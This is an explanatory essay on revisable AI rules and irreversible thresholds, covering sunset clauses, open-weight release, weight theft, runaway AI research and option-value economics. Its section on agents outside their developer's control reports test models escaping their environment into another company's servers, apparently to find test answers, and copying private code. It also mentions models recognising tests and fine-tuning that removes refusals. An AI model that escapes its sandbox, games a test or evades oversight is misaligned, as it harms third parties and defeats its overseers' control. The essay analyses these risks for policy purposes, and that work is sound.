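# Revisable AI rules and irreversible capability thresholds: sunset, review, amendment and withdrawal clauses

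## Why AI rules are made revisable, and where that fails

Governments and companies write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) before they know what the next generation of systems will be able to do. Because they expect to get some things wrong, they often include *revisability clauses*, which set a date for the rule to end, require a review, provide a procedure for changing it or, in a treaty, give members a right to leave. These clauses suit subjects where people can repair a mistake after noticing it, which may not be possible for some of what AI rules govern. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them, and no later law will bring every copy back.

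### A five-year ban

Suppose a legislature bans training any AI model that can do the work of a leading AI research team without human help. The ban takes effect on 1 January 2027 and expires on 31 December 2031 unless the legislature votes to renew it.

Suppose the ban is a mistake, because such models would have been safe and useful. Expiry then works as the drafters hoped. The law ends without needing a majority to repeal it, and developers train the models. The country has lost five years of benefits, and that loss is permanent for a patient who died waiting for a drug. But the country can still build the models in 2032, much as it could have in 2027.

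Suppose instead that the ban is right, because a model of this kind would have a fair chance of escaping its developers' control. In December 2031 the legislature is deadlocked over another issue, so the renewal vote slips to the following summer and the ban lapses. One developer already has the chips and a plan, and trains the model before the vote. In August the legislature renews the ban by a large majority, in the same words. The renewed ban forbids further training runs, but the model still exists, and so does the knowledge of how to make it. Lawmakers could order the developer to delete the model, which might work while there was one copy in one building but would not work after a leak.

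If each renewal vote independently has a probability p of failing, the chance that the ban has never lapsed after n votes is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 10 per cent, that is 59 per cent after five votes and 35 per cent after ten. Yet if each lapse lasts a year, the ban is in force about 98 per cent of the time. That is close to full protection for a rule on river pollution, where the harm depends on the total, but for a rule against something that need happen only once, the chance of never lapsing matters far more.

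These figures are crude, because a lapse does harm only if somebody is ready to take advantage of it, and a legislature that has renewed a ban four times will probably renew it a fifth time. Even a ban that lapses after 25 years gives people 25 years to prepare.

### The parts of a revisable rule

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. It would create a testing programme for advanced AI systems in the Department of Energy and fine developers who don't take part at least $1 million a day.

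The bill closes with a *sunset clause*, which ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The programme terminates after seven years "unless renewed by Congress". The bill also has a *review clause*, which requires a rule to be re-examined at set times or after set events but doesn't change it automatically. Every year the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress an updated plan for permanent oversight, but Congress would not have to act on it. An *amendment clause* sets out who may change a rule while it stays in force, and how. Under this bill, the Secretary may propose a new definition of an "advanced artificial intelligence system", which takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. A *withdrawal clause* lets a state leave a treaty, usually after a notice period, so a domestic statute has no use for one. If several countries had adopted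 the five-year ban by treaty, such a clause might let any of them leave on six months' notice.

A clause's *default outcome* is what happens if nobody acts by the deadline, and it matters more than the clause's name. The Senate bill has two clauses with opposite defaults. If Congress does not act by the sunset date, the testing programme ends, but if it does not act on the Secretary's new definition, the old definition stays in force. The sunset covers only the programme. A separate section, which forbids deployment by anyone who does not take part, has no end date. After seven years, a developer would therefore be required to take part in a programme that no longer existed, and a court would have to decide what that meant.

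An expiry can also bring regulation back. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would bar state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress did nothing when the three years ended, the states would regain their power to legislate.

*Entrenchment* means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, or impossible to change lawfully. The five-year ban would be entrenched if repealing it took two-thirds of both chambers. A "permanent" law need not be entrenched. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence. The announcement from Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the ban as permanent and an accompanying pause on advanced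 AI development as temporary. But as an ordinary statute, the ban would stay in force only unless a later Congress repealed it by an ordinary majority.

Drafters also have to decide at what point a rule starts to apply. A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which a rule or policy requires a different response. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, sets its capability threshold at systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), used as a proxy for capability. Hawley and Blumenthal chose 10²⁶ operations.

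Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains the appeal of the second approach. Regulators can track chips and energy, training scale roughly predicts what a model will be able to do, and the burden falls on the few companies that can afford huge training runs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP until President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his new term. Caputo worries that developers can raise capability in ways the training figure does not capture, such as having a model reason for longer when it answers. Caputo wrote when reports suggested that gains from training scale alone were running out, but the objection holds even if they were not, because a fixed threshold becomes outdated once developers can reach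 the same capability another way.

### Why legislators want a way back

Scholars of technology law call the gap between fast-moving technology and slow-moving law the *pacing problem*, which is also the subtitle of a 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. The gap has both technological and political causes. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) includes among them a government that has become more dysfunctional and less able to adapt.

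AI is an extreme case. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that models that could hardly program four years earlier now wrote most of the software produced inside the big AI firms. Four years is less than one term of the five-year ban. A legislature that fixed its definitions in 2027 and could not change them until 2032 would end up applying them to systems that did not exist when it wrote them.

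A review clause does not by itself keep a law up to date with AI. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025) examines eight EU digital laws and finds many review clauses, but the review cycles typically run three or five years, and only the European Commission can start a revision.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a deeper difficulty, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. Morozov (2012), in *The Collingridge Dilemma*, quotes the book's best-known line: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. People know too little to control a technology early on, and later they lack the power to, because users, firms and investors have arranged themselves around it.

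Amodei applies this to the AI policy debates of 2023 and 2024. Anthropic expected serious risks then but could not tell what form they would take, so rules written in advance might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real danger. The company backed laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. Amodei says such early measures aim to "preserve optionality", which is close to what economists call option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence strong enough for binding rules, including a government power to block the release of dangerous models. Amodei runs a company that those rules would cover, which is a reason for some caution about the account, though companies lobbying for their own interests do not usually ask for a government power to block their products.

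A revisability clause seems a natural answer to the dilemma because it lets legislators act early, while the technology is still easy to steer, and correct the rules when they know more. Collingridge would have approved of part of this. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, argue that people often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with his proposed response. He advised choosing decisions with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of applying a remedy if the decision turns out to be wrong, keeping several technical options alive, and avoiding decisions that can't be taken in small steps.

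By Collingridge's test, the five-year ban is easy to correct if it proves mistaken, because it can be left to expire, but the training run it forbids may be very hard to correct. A drafter who applies the test only to the rule, and not to the act it covers, will make the rule as easy to drop as possible.

### What a lapse makes permanent

As Collingridge described the dilemma, controlling a technology late is expensive and slow, which implies that it is still possible. History mostly supports this. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that rules usually arrive late and then catch up. Americans, for example, put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began cleaning them up. The article counts this pattern as a success only if no sudden collapse or irreversible change comes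 first. It also places AI among the technologies whose boundaries are too loose for fixed legal definitions, a problem that let researchers work around clumsy bans on cloning and stem-cell work. The case for revising AI rules often is therefore strong, but it assumes that harm can be repaired later, which may not be true of AI.

Lawmakers may be able to revise an AI rule but not reverse the development it governs. An *irreversible threshold* is a point after which nobody can restore the earlier state, or can do so only at prohibitive cost. A rule that guards one needs a stricter test than whether lawmakers can change their minds. For each way a clause could end the rule, weaken it or leave it out of date, the test is what somebody could do in the meantime that restoring the rule would not undo. If they could do little, the clause is a low-risk way to guard against error. If they could train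 a model that crosses the threshold, a single failure of the clause could defeat the rule's purpose.

This test does not automatically favour strictness, because keeping a rule can also remove options. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If he is right, a country that bans the technology alone could lose its position for good, and letting a domestic ban lapse might be less dangerous than keeping it. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The dispute is partly over whether losing the lead or losing control of the technology would be irreversible. Technological leads have often changed hands, so Trump's premise needs an argument that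 AI is different, perhaps because the leader's systems would speed up its own research. If that argument holds, the first crossing of the threshold is also more dangerous.

The default outcomes of the rules described so far show how much depends on inaction.

| Rule | If the legislature does nothing | What could become permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Invented five-year ban | The ban ends after five years | A model above the threshold, and the knowledge of how to build it |
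| Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme | Testing ends after seven years | The release of untested models, including open releases |
| Hawley–Blumenthal definition | The line stays at 10²⁶ operations | Dangerous models that developers train below the line |
| Sanders–Casar ban and pause | The ban stays; the pause lasts until a new agency has rules in place | A lead that developers abroad gain, if such leads last |
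| Obernolte–Trahan bar on state laws | States can legislate again after three years | Whatever developers did in those years that a state would have stopped |

### The timetable in late 2026

These questions have become more pressing because more can now happen within one legislative term. Sanders announced the superintelligence ban on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went beyond the June proposals with a set of principles for AI legislation.

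Forecasters have also been predicting earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, a research group, tracks the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for that point moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and the group shortened its forecasts slightly again in August. Forecasts that shift by more than a year in one quarter deserve limited trust in either direction. But even on the mid-2028 date, the legislature that passed the five-year ban would hold its first renewal vote more than three years after AI had taken over most of the programming that a forbidden training run requires.

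## Which AI thresholds cannot be undone

In the example of the five-year ban, the leak, not the training run, put the model beyond lawmakers' control. AI rules tend to blur this difference because people use "threshold" for a number in a law, an ability of a model, and an act such as publishing the model.

### A number, an ability and an act

A *legal threshold* is a number or definition that determines when a rule applies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A developer who exceeded that limit would break the treaty whether or not the resulting model was dangerous.

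The number also becomes a less accurate measure of ability over time, as Caputo warned. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The open model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. At that rate, a developer could train an equally capable model within the treaty's limit 16 months later. To address this, the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the figure and would restrict research that reduces the computation needed.

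A capability threshold concerns the model itself. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, write that a company's safety policy should require it to have a matching level of protection in place, or pause, if tests show that a model has reached a set level of danger. A company whose model crosses the threshold can still take it out of use. OpenAI did this in July 2026, after models under test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it.

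The acts that cannot be undone are usually those that put a capability beyond the reach of whoever made it. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) scores the damage a misaligned model could do as C × A × R, where C is training compute, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach into other systems and users, with A and R each on a scale from 0 to 1. A very capable model in a sealed environment has an R near zero, so its score is near zero too. But R can jump as soon as somebody connects the model to other systems, so Mehta gives highly capable models a minimum R above zero.

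A rule can set strict capability limits and still fail to cover the irreversible step of releasing a model's weights. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but reportedly leaves out open ones. Developers could withdraw the closed models after release, but not the open ones.

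### Publishing or stealing a model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, cut off a user, improve the safeguards or shut the service down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses these powers over every downloaded copy. The loss begins when someone first downloads the model and keeps the file or passes it on, which happens soon after release if the model is eagerly awaited. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Chinese AI company Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, calls open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

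Some partial remedies remain. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that motivated people can still find copies stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a repaired version, but nobody has to install it. Running and modifying the largest models takes skill and expensive hardware, so at first the danger comes mostly from well-funded groups. But a skilled team can strip out the safeguards and post the result for everyone else.

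A little further training undoes refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Tse and colleagues trust removing dangerous material from the training data more, since nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never learned. But a user can still supply the missing information when running the model. If a developer discovers after release that a model is too dangerous, the framework offers only "ecosystem-level responses", which in practice means defending against the model instead of withdrawing it.

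A developer has more choices before it publishes a model's weights. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then opened wider access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. It could have reversed the first two steps, but not the publication of the weights.

Users often want this permanence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists it as a benefit of open models, because a hospital or laboratory that builds on one knows that no supplier can alter or discontinue the model.

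Theft has similar effects, except that the developer may not know about it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) estimates that a model's weights can be copied covertly in minutes to hours, and proposes checks meant to stretch this to days or years. It uses a scale of five security levels, on which level 3 would probably stop organised criminals or disloyal insiders and level 5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. No laboratory publishes its level, but one specialist guessed in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, that most leading laboratories were between levels 2 and 3.

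A thief who wants an advantage has reason to keep the file private, so few copies may exist, and a government could in principle recover them all. But it would first have to learn of the theft and locate every copy.

### How fast capabilities spread

Deleting a model removes the capability from one company, but others may be close behind, partly because they learn the same methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that training methods are harder to protect than weights, because they exist in code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories. Some of the most valuable methods can be explained in a phone call. A thief who steals weights gets one working model, but a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

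There is usually no clear moment when a method leaks, and people who have learned it can't be made to forget it. Three things limit the damage. The recipient still needs chips, data and engineers. Some methods lose their value within weeks as better ones replace them. The owner can also keep unpublished details secret by dividing the knowledge among small teams.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes this spread of methods in a model of a leader and a follower who starts six months behind. Each month the follower closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap by absorbing the leader's methods, and it also makes progress of its own. If that fraction were a tenth, for example, and the leader stopped work, less than a third of the gap would remain after a year, even if the follower did no research. A leader that resumed after a long pause would not get its old lead back.

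Several groups have measured how long a capability takes to appear in models that anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open and closed models on tests of hacking skill. The research group Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks, and lists its other estimates in *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks and measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model doing so.

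| Source | What it compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking skill, open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking skill, models released by June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skill, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
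| *How far behind are open models* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

AISI found the gap in hacking skill narrowing, while the LessWrong analysis found the overall gap growing since January 2025. The LessWrong analysis also found a larger gap on private tests than on public ones, which suggests that developers of open models train, deliberately or not, on material resembling the public tests. The private figure may be too high, though, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that can degrade their performance. All the estimates put the gap at under a year.

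These estimates are also all retrospective, because an analyst can measure a gap only once an open model has closed it. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the jump in hacking skill that two closed models made in April 2026. The lag also depends on companies continuing to publish their models. If the main Chinese developers stopped, it would lengthen even though no knowledge had been lost.

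The cost of using a capability also falls quickly. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, performed about as well on AISI's shorter hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. On the tasks that both models solved every time, the average cost at advertised prices was $12.50 for Claude and $0.28 for DeepSeek. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the best systems by a year or less.

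Judging by these figures, a company that locks a dangerous model away gains some months before somebody else publishes an equivalent. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

### Agents outside their developer's control

An AI agent is a model that takes actions, such as running code or using websites, to reach a goal. Its developer can normally stop it by switching off the computers it runs on. Once copies of the agent run on machines outside the developer's control and can replace any machines they lose, no single organisation could shut the agent down.

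The Hugging Face breach fell well short of this. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and entered Hugging Face's servers, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face's security team stopped them, and OpenAI could still disable its prototype, but some of the damage was permanent. Passwords can be changed, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also downloaded four private code repositories, and no one can make that information secret again.

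Nobody has measured how quickly a self-sustaining agent would spread, or how much of it defenders could remove. Defenders could use some of the tools they use against malicious software, such as closing accounts and cutting off servers, but the agent may change its tactics. Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve companies' safety policies and found that the measures against loss of control were mostly directions for research. Scher and colleagues treat loss of control as irreversible in the fullest sense. They think humanity would probably survive war, misuse or mass unemployment caused by AI, but might never recover from systems capable of taking power.

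Publishing weights makes one part of losing control easier, since an agent built on a public model does not need to steal its own weights. Tse and colleagues nevertheless leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They promise to add it if such evidence appears, but that would do little about models already published by then.

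### AI research that speeds itself up

If AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, each better model may speed up the search for the next. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) puts this into an economic model. Capability F runs from 0, an AI that can take over the coding at a leading company, to 1, an AI that beats the top human experts in every science. Its rate of growth is

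dF/dt = φ(F) × (research compute)^½

where φ(F), the productivity of research, rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1. The exponent means that four times the compute only doubles the pace. Total compute doubles every six months. With these settings, F takes about 15 months to reach one half and only about 3 more to reach 1.

Better AI researchers account for only part of that acceleration. If φ stayed constant and a steady share of the growing compute went to research, the first half of the progress would take about 11 of the 18 months and the second half about 7. The feedback shortens the second half from 7 months to 3. An annual review in month 12 would find F at about 0.3, and the next review would come six months after F had reached 1.

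These are assumptions chosen for a model, and real bottlenecks, such as experiments that take a fixed time to run, could stretch the schedule. Amodei's statement that AI writes most of the software inside the big AI firms shows that AI does much of the work, but not how much faster research goes. People inside the process are poor judges of that speedup. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools while believing that the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Those tools are now out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but people could misjudge their own speed in either direction. A better sign would be a rise in measured efficiency, such as the roughly threefold yearly gain that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report.

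No single step in this process is irreversible. In month 16 a government could still order the developer to stop its computers and delete its models, although the researchers would remember the methods. But the time to notice the change, agree on a response and carry it out runs out. On these numbers, a legislature that needs a year to pass a law has lost its chance by about month 6.

### Concentrated power and economic dependence

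A lasting concentration of power would make it impossible to remove a ruling group by an election, a strike or a mutiny. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse orders. If AI did the surveillance, policing and much of the work, refusal would matter less, and the ruling group might also fix its values permanently. It would be hard to tell when this had happened, because elections and courts could keep operating after they had stopped constraining anyone. Foreign governments or splits within the ruling group could still undo the concentration of power, and dictatorships that looked permanent have collapsed before. Any answer to whether AI would remove the usual causes of collapse is a guess.

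This possibility complicates the case against publishing weights. Tse and colleagues count spreading power beyond a few countries and companies among the benefits of open models. A rule that prevents an irreversible release could therefore contribute to a permanent monopoly, particularly if AI-driven research lets the leader keep widening its lead.

Economic dependence is a milder case. Hospitals, banks and power companies that come to rely on AI could still switch it off, but doing so becomes more expensive every year as people lose the skills, and organisations the staff, to work without it. How quickly this dependence develops is disputed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* contrasts the 100 million users that ChatGPT gained in two months with the regulation, liability worries and reorganisation that slow adoption in firms. People can also use a chatbot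 without depending on it. Dependence probably takes years to build, and a government that saw it coming could keep manual systems running, at a cost, much as hospitals keep backup generators.

### Why a crossing may come to light late

Tests establish only a minimum for what a model can do, because someone else may get more out of it with a better method or further training. A developer might publish a model's weights in March after it passes every safety test, and in September a stranger might find a way of training it that takes it over the capability threshold. Crossing that threshold should have prevented the release, but by then the release cannot be undone. Testing is also becoming less reliable, as Tse and colleagues note, because advanced models increasingly tell tests apart from real use.

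Incidents also come to light slowly. According to Axios, OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic and Meta announced in the weeks after it that their own models had broken into real systems during testing. OpenAI's later review found a few more cases in which its models had used accounts on other companies' services. In each of these cases, a company had logs to search. When a thief copies a model, the company still has the original, so it may have no reason to look.

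Some thresholds are crossed gradually. Each open release may add only a little risk to what is already available, so a regulator could reasonably approve each one and still end up with a total risk that it would have refused at the start.

### A test for irreversibility

One objection is that every act is irreversible to some degree. A government that had delayed large changes on principle would have delayed the Industrial Revolution, and the five-year ban itself leads to deaths that nobody can reverse. A strict definition is indeed useless, because it would put a model that translates menus in the same class as one that helps people make weapons, since the files of both are equally impossible to recall.

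A more useful test first compares the cost of restoring the earlier situation, or something close enough to it, with the harm of leaving things as they are. If restoration costs less than the harm, the act counts as reversible. If it costs more or is impossible, the size of the harm determines how much care the act deserves. The menu translator is irreversible by this test, but that hardly matters because the harm is so small. For the same reason, Tse and colleagues advise judging an open model by its *marginal risk*, the danger it adds beyond that of what people can already get elsewhere.

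Reversibility also depends on time. An act is irreversible for the people responsible if they need longer to detect the problem, decide what to do and do it than the time W between the act and the point at which restoration becomes impossible, however easy the remedy would have been. Stolen weights can be beyond recovery within hours, while detection may take weeks. In the economic model of AI research, W shrinks to about three months by the halfway point. With economic dependence, W is probably several years, which leaves time for ordinary lawmaking. The same act can therefore be reversible for a company that can switch off its servers in an hour and irreversible for a parliament.

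The test does not determine how large the harm would be, which is usually what people disagree about. Scher and colleagues regard a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as reason enough for a worldwide halt, whereas a reader who puts the chance at one in a million would apply the same test and permit most releases. The result can also change over time. Publishing a model becomes less harmful if defenders repair the weaknesses it could exploit, although publication remains just as permanent.

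## The value of waiting when one choice is permanent

Some irreversible acts are worth doing, so knowing that a threshold is permanent does not settle whether or when to cross it. Economists first worked out how much extra caution a permanent choice deserves by studying land development. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered natural areas whose future value is uncertain. An owner who leaves a valley wild can still build on it next year, but building on it is permanent. Claude Henry analysed the same kind of problem that year and named the result the *irreversibility effect*. If one choice is permanent and better information is coming, the permanent choice must offer more than a comparison of average gains and losses would require.

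### The two-period formula

Divide time into now and later. A government that crosses a threshold now stays across it, while one that holds back can choose again later. Let b be the average extra gain from crossing now instead of later. Let B be the gain or loss from crossing later, which nobody knows yet but everybody will know by then. Then

value of crossing now = b + E[B]

value of waiting = E[max(B, 0)]

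where E means the average over all the possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. The term max(B, 0) appears because a government that has waited will cross only if B turns out to be positive. Subtracting one line from the other shows that crossing now is the better choice only if

b ≥ E[max(−B, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average loss the government avoids by waiting. If no information were coming, any positive b would justify crossing at once, provided crossing was worthwhile on average. The result does not depend on a dislike of risk, since the formula uses plain averages.

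### An illustration

The figures in this example are made up to show how the formula behaves. Crossing the threshold has a value of 100 if the system is safe and −500 if it is unsafe, and the system has a 0.1 chance of being unsafe. The expected value of crossing now is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, so a government that had to choose today between crossing and never crossing would cross.

Suppose the government can wait a year instead. A safe crossing next year is worth 90, which is 10 less than one now, because the benefits arrive later. If tests during the year show for certain whether the system is safe, the government crosses only if it is, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. In the formula, b is 9 and the avoidable loss is 50, so waiting is worth 41 more than crossing now.

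On the same figures, a government that had to choose between crossing the threshold now and never crossing it would accept any chance of disaster below 1 in 6 (about 17 per cent). If it could wait a year and learn the truth, it should cross now only if that chance were below about 2 per cent.

Real tests miss some unsafe systems. If they catch a share q of them, waiting is worth 31 + 50q, which exceeds the 40 from crossing at once when q is above 0.18, so even poor tests can justify the delay. False alarms can cancel this advantage. Tests that catch half the unsafe systems make waiting worth 56, but if they also reject a fifth of the safe ones, the figure drops to 39.8 and the government would do slightly better to cross at once.

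"Option value" can mean two different quantities. Environmental economists use *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying a permanent commitment. Here that is 50, the difference between waiting with perfect tests (81) and waiting without tests (31). Investment theorists usually mean the net gain from waiting, after subtracting the loss from delay, and here that is 41. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) discusses how the two ideas are related. The difference matters for AI because someone can show that waiting would teach us a great deal without showing that what we learn is worth more than what we lose by delaying.

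### A rival who may cross first

The example so far assumed that nobody else could cross the threshold. Suppose instead that a rival government crosses during the year with probability r, without testing. If the rival's system is safe, its crossing is worth 50 to the government that waited, perhaps because that government shares in new medicines but loses influence. If the system is unsafe, the government that waited loses 500, the same as if it had built the system itself. A crossing by the rival is therefore worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 500 = −5, and waiting with perfect tests is worth 81 − 86r. Waiting is better than crossing now only if r is below about 0.48.

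The answer depends heavily on how bad it would be for the rival to win.

| Value to the waiting government of a safe crossing by the rival | Waiting pays while r is below (perfect tests) | Waiting pays while r is below (tests that catch half) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |

In the bottom row, the government values success equally whoever achieves it, so it should wait however fast the rival is moving. In the top row, it should hurry even if the rival is fairly unlikely to succeed first. Much of the disagreement between people who want to race and people who want to pause is about which row describes the world, and they can disagree about that even if they estimate the danger to be the same.

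The table treats r as fixed, but a rival may slow down because it sees the other side slowing down. In January 2026 Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both indicated they would prefer a pause if every competitor joined. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use their remarks in *Racing to Ruin* to introduce a model of two firms that earn more as their technology advances. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how advanced the leader is. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the percentage gain in profits from a little more progress no longer exceeds the added chance of ruin. Each firm knows that if it stops there, its rival will notice and stop too.

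If news of a stop travels slowly, the model has some outcomes in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although both would have preferred to stop together. The same happens if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other is the kind that never stops. Better monitoring does not always help. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for its rival to stop first, until detection becomes fast enough to remove the temptation. The firms in the model know how the danger grows with the technology, but real laboratories do not.

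In a related argument about states, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds conditions under which a state acting in its own interest would choose a moratorium on superintelligence, although critics say each state would gain by defecting. The bottom row of the table gives a simple example of such a condition.

### Choices of degree

The formula suits the decision to publish a model's weights, which is close to all-or-nothing. The prospect of learning can justify less caution when a decision is a matter of degree, such as how much computation to put into the next model or how many people to give access to it.

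*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a general condition for the irreversibility effect, in which the prospect of better information makes it best to do less of an irreversible activity now. Let x be the amount of the activity in the first period, and let J(x, π) be the best average outcome still achievable if people hold beliefs π when they make the second decision. The slope ∂J/∂x is the value of doing slightly more now. If this slope is a concave function of beliefs (it curves downwards), the effect holds. If it is convex, the effect is reversed and a larger x is best. If it is neither, the result can go either way. The curvature matters because learning spreads beliefs out, towards "certainly safe" or "certainly dangerous", and averaging a concave function over a wider spread gives a lower value for doing more now.

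Expecting to learn more can weaken the case for caution now, as with pollution. A country that will know in ten years how harmful a gas is can cut emissions sharply then if the news is bad. Because it expects to be able to correct itself, it may reasonably emit more in the meantime than a country that will never find out.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a good whose use may cause damage later. They found that the prospect of scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's *prudence* is more than twice their *absolute risk aversion*. Here u is the satisfaction people get from consumption, c. Absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, measures how much they dislike a gamble. Prudence, −u‴/u″, measures how much extra they save when the future becomes uncertain. For the most common textbook function, u = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), the condition reduces to γ < 1. Economists often set γ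 at 1 or more, which does not meet the condition.

Later work partly restored support for the effect. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007) reports that it holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

For AI, the option argument is strongest when a single act is irreversible. It is a weaker argument for scaling up more slowly, because its supporters would also have to show that correcting course later would be too late or too hard.

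### Learning that comes only from building

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time whether or not anybody develops the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called this "independent learning". This assumption suits a valley, which botanists can survey while the developer waits, but it suits AI less well, because researchers may have to build a very capable system to find out how it behaves. If researchers learn nothing by waiting, q is zero, waiting is worth 31, and the government in the illustration should cross now.

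That conclusion holds only if crossing is a single step. A developer can often go part of the way, learn something and stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that learns both by scaling a technology up and by letting time pass. The firm cannot scale back down. It may bear less of the harm than society does or keep more of the gains, and it may know things the regulator does not. The rule that does best in the worst case is an *adaptive speed limit*. In each period the regulator caps the technology at the level it would choose itself given the evidence so far, and the firm can go as slowly as it likes below the cap.

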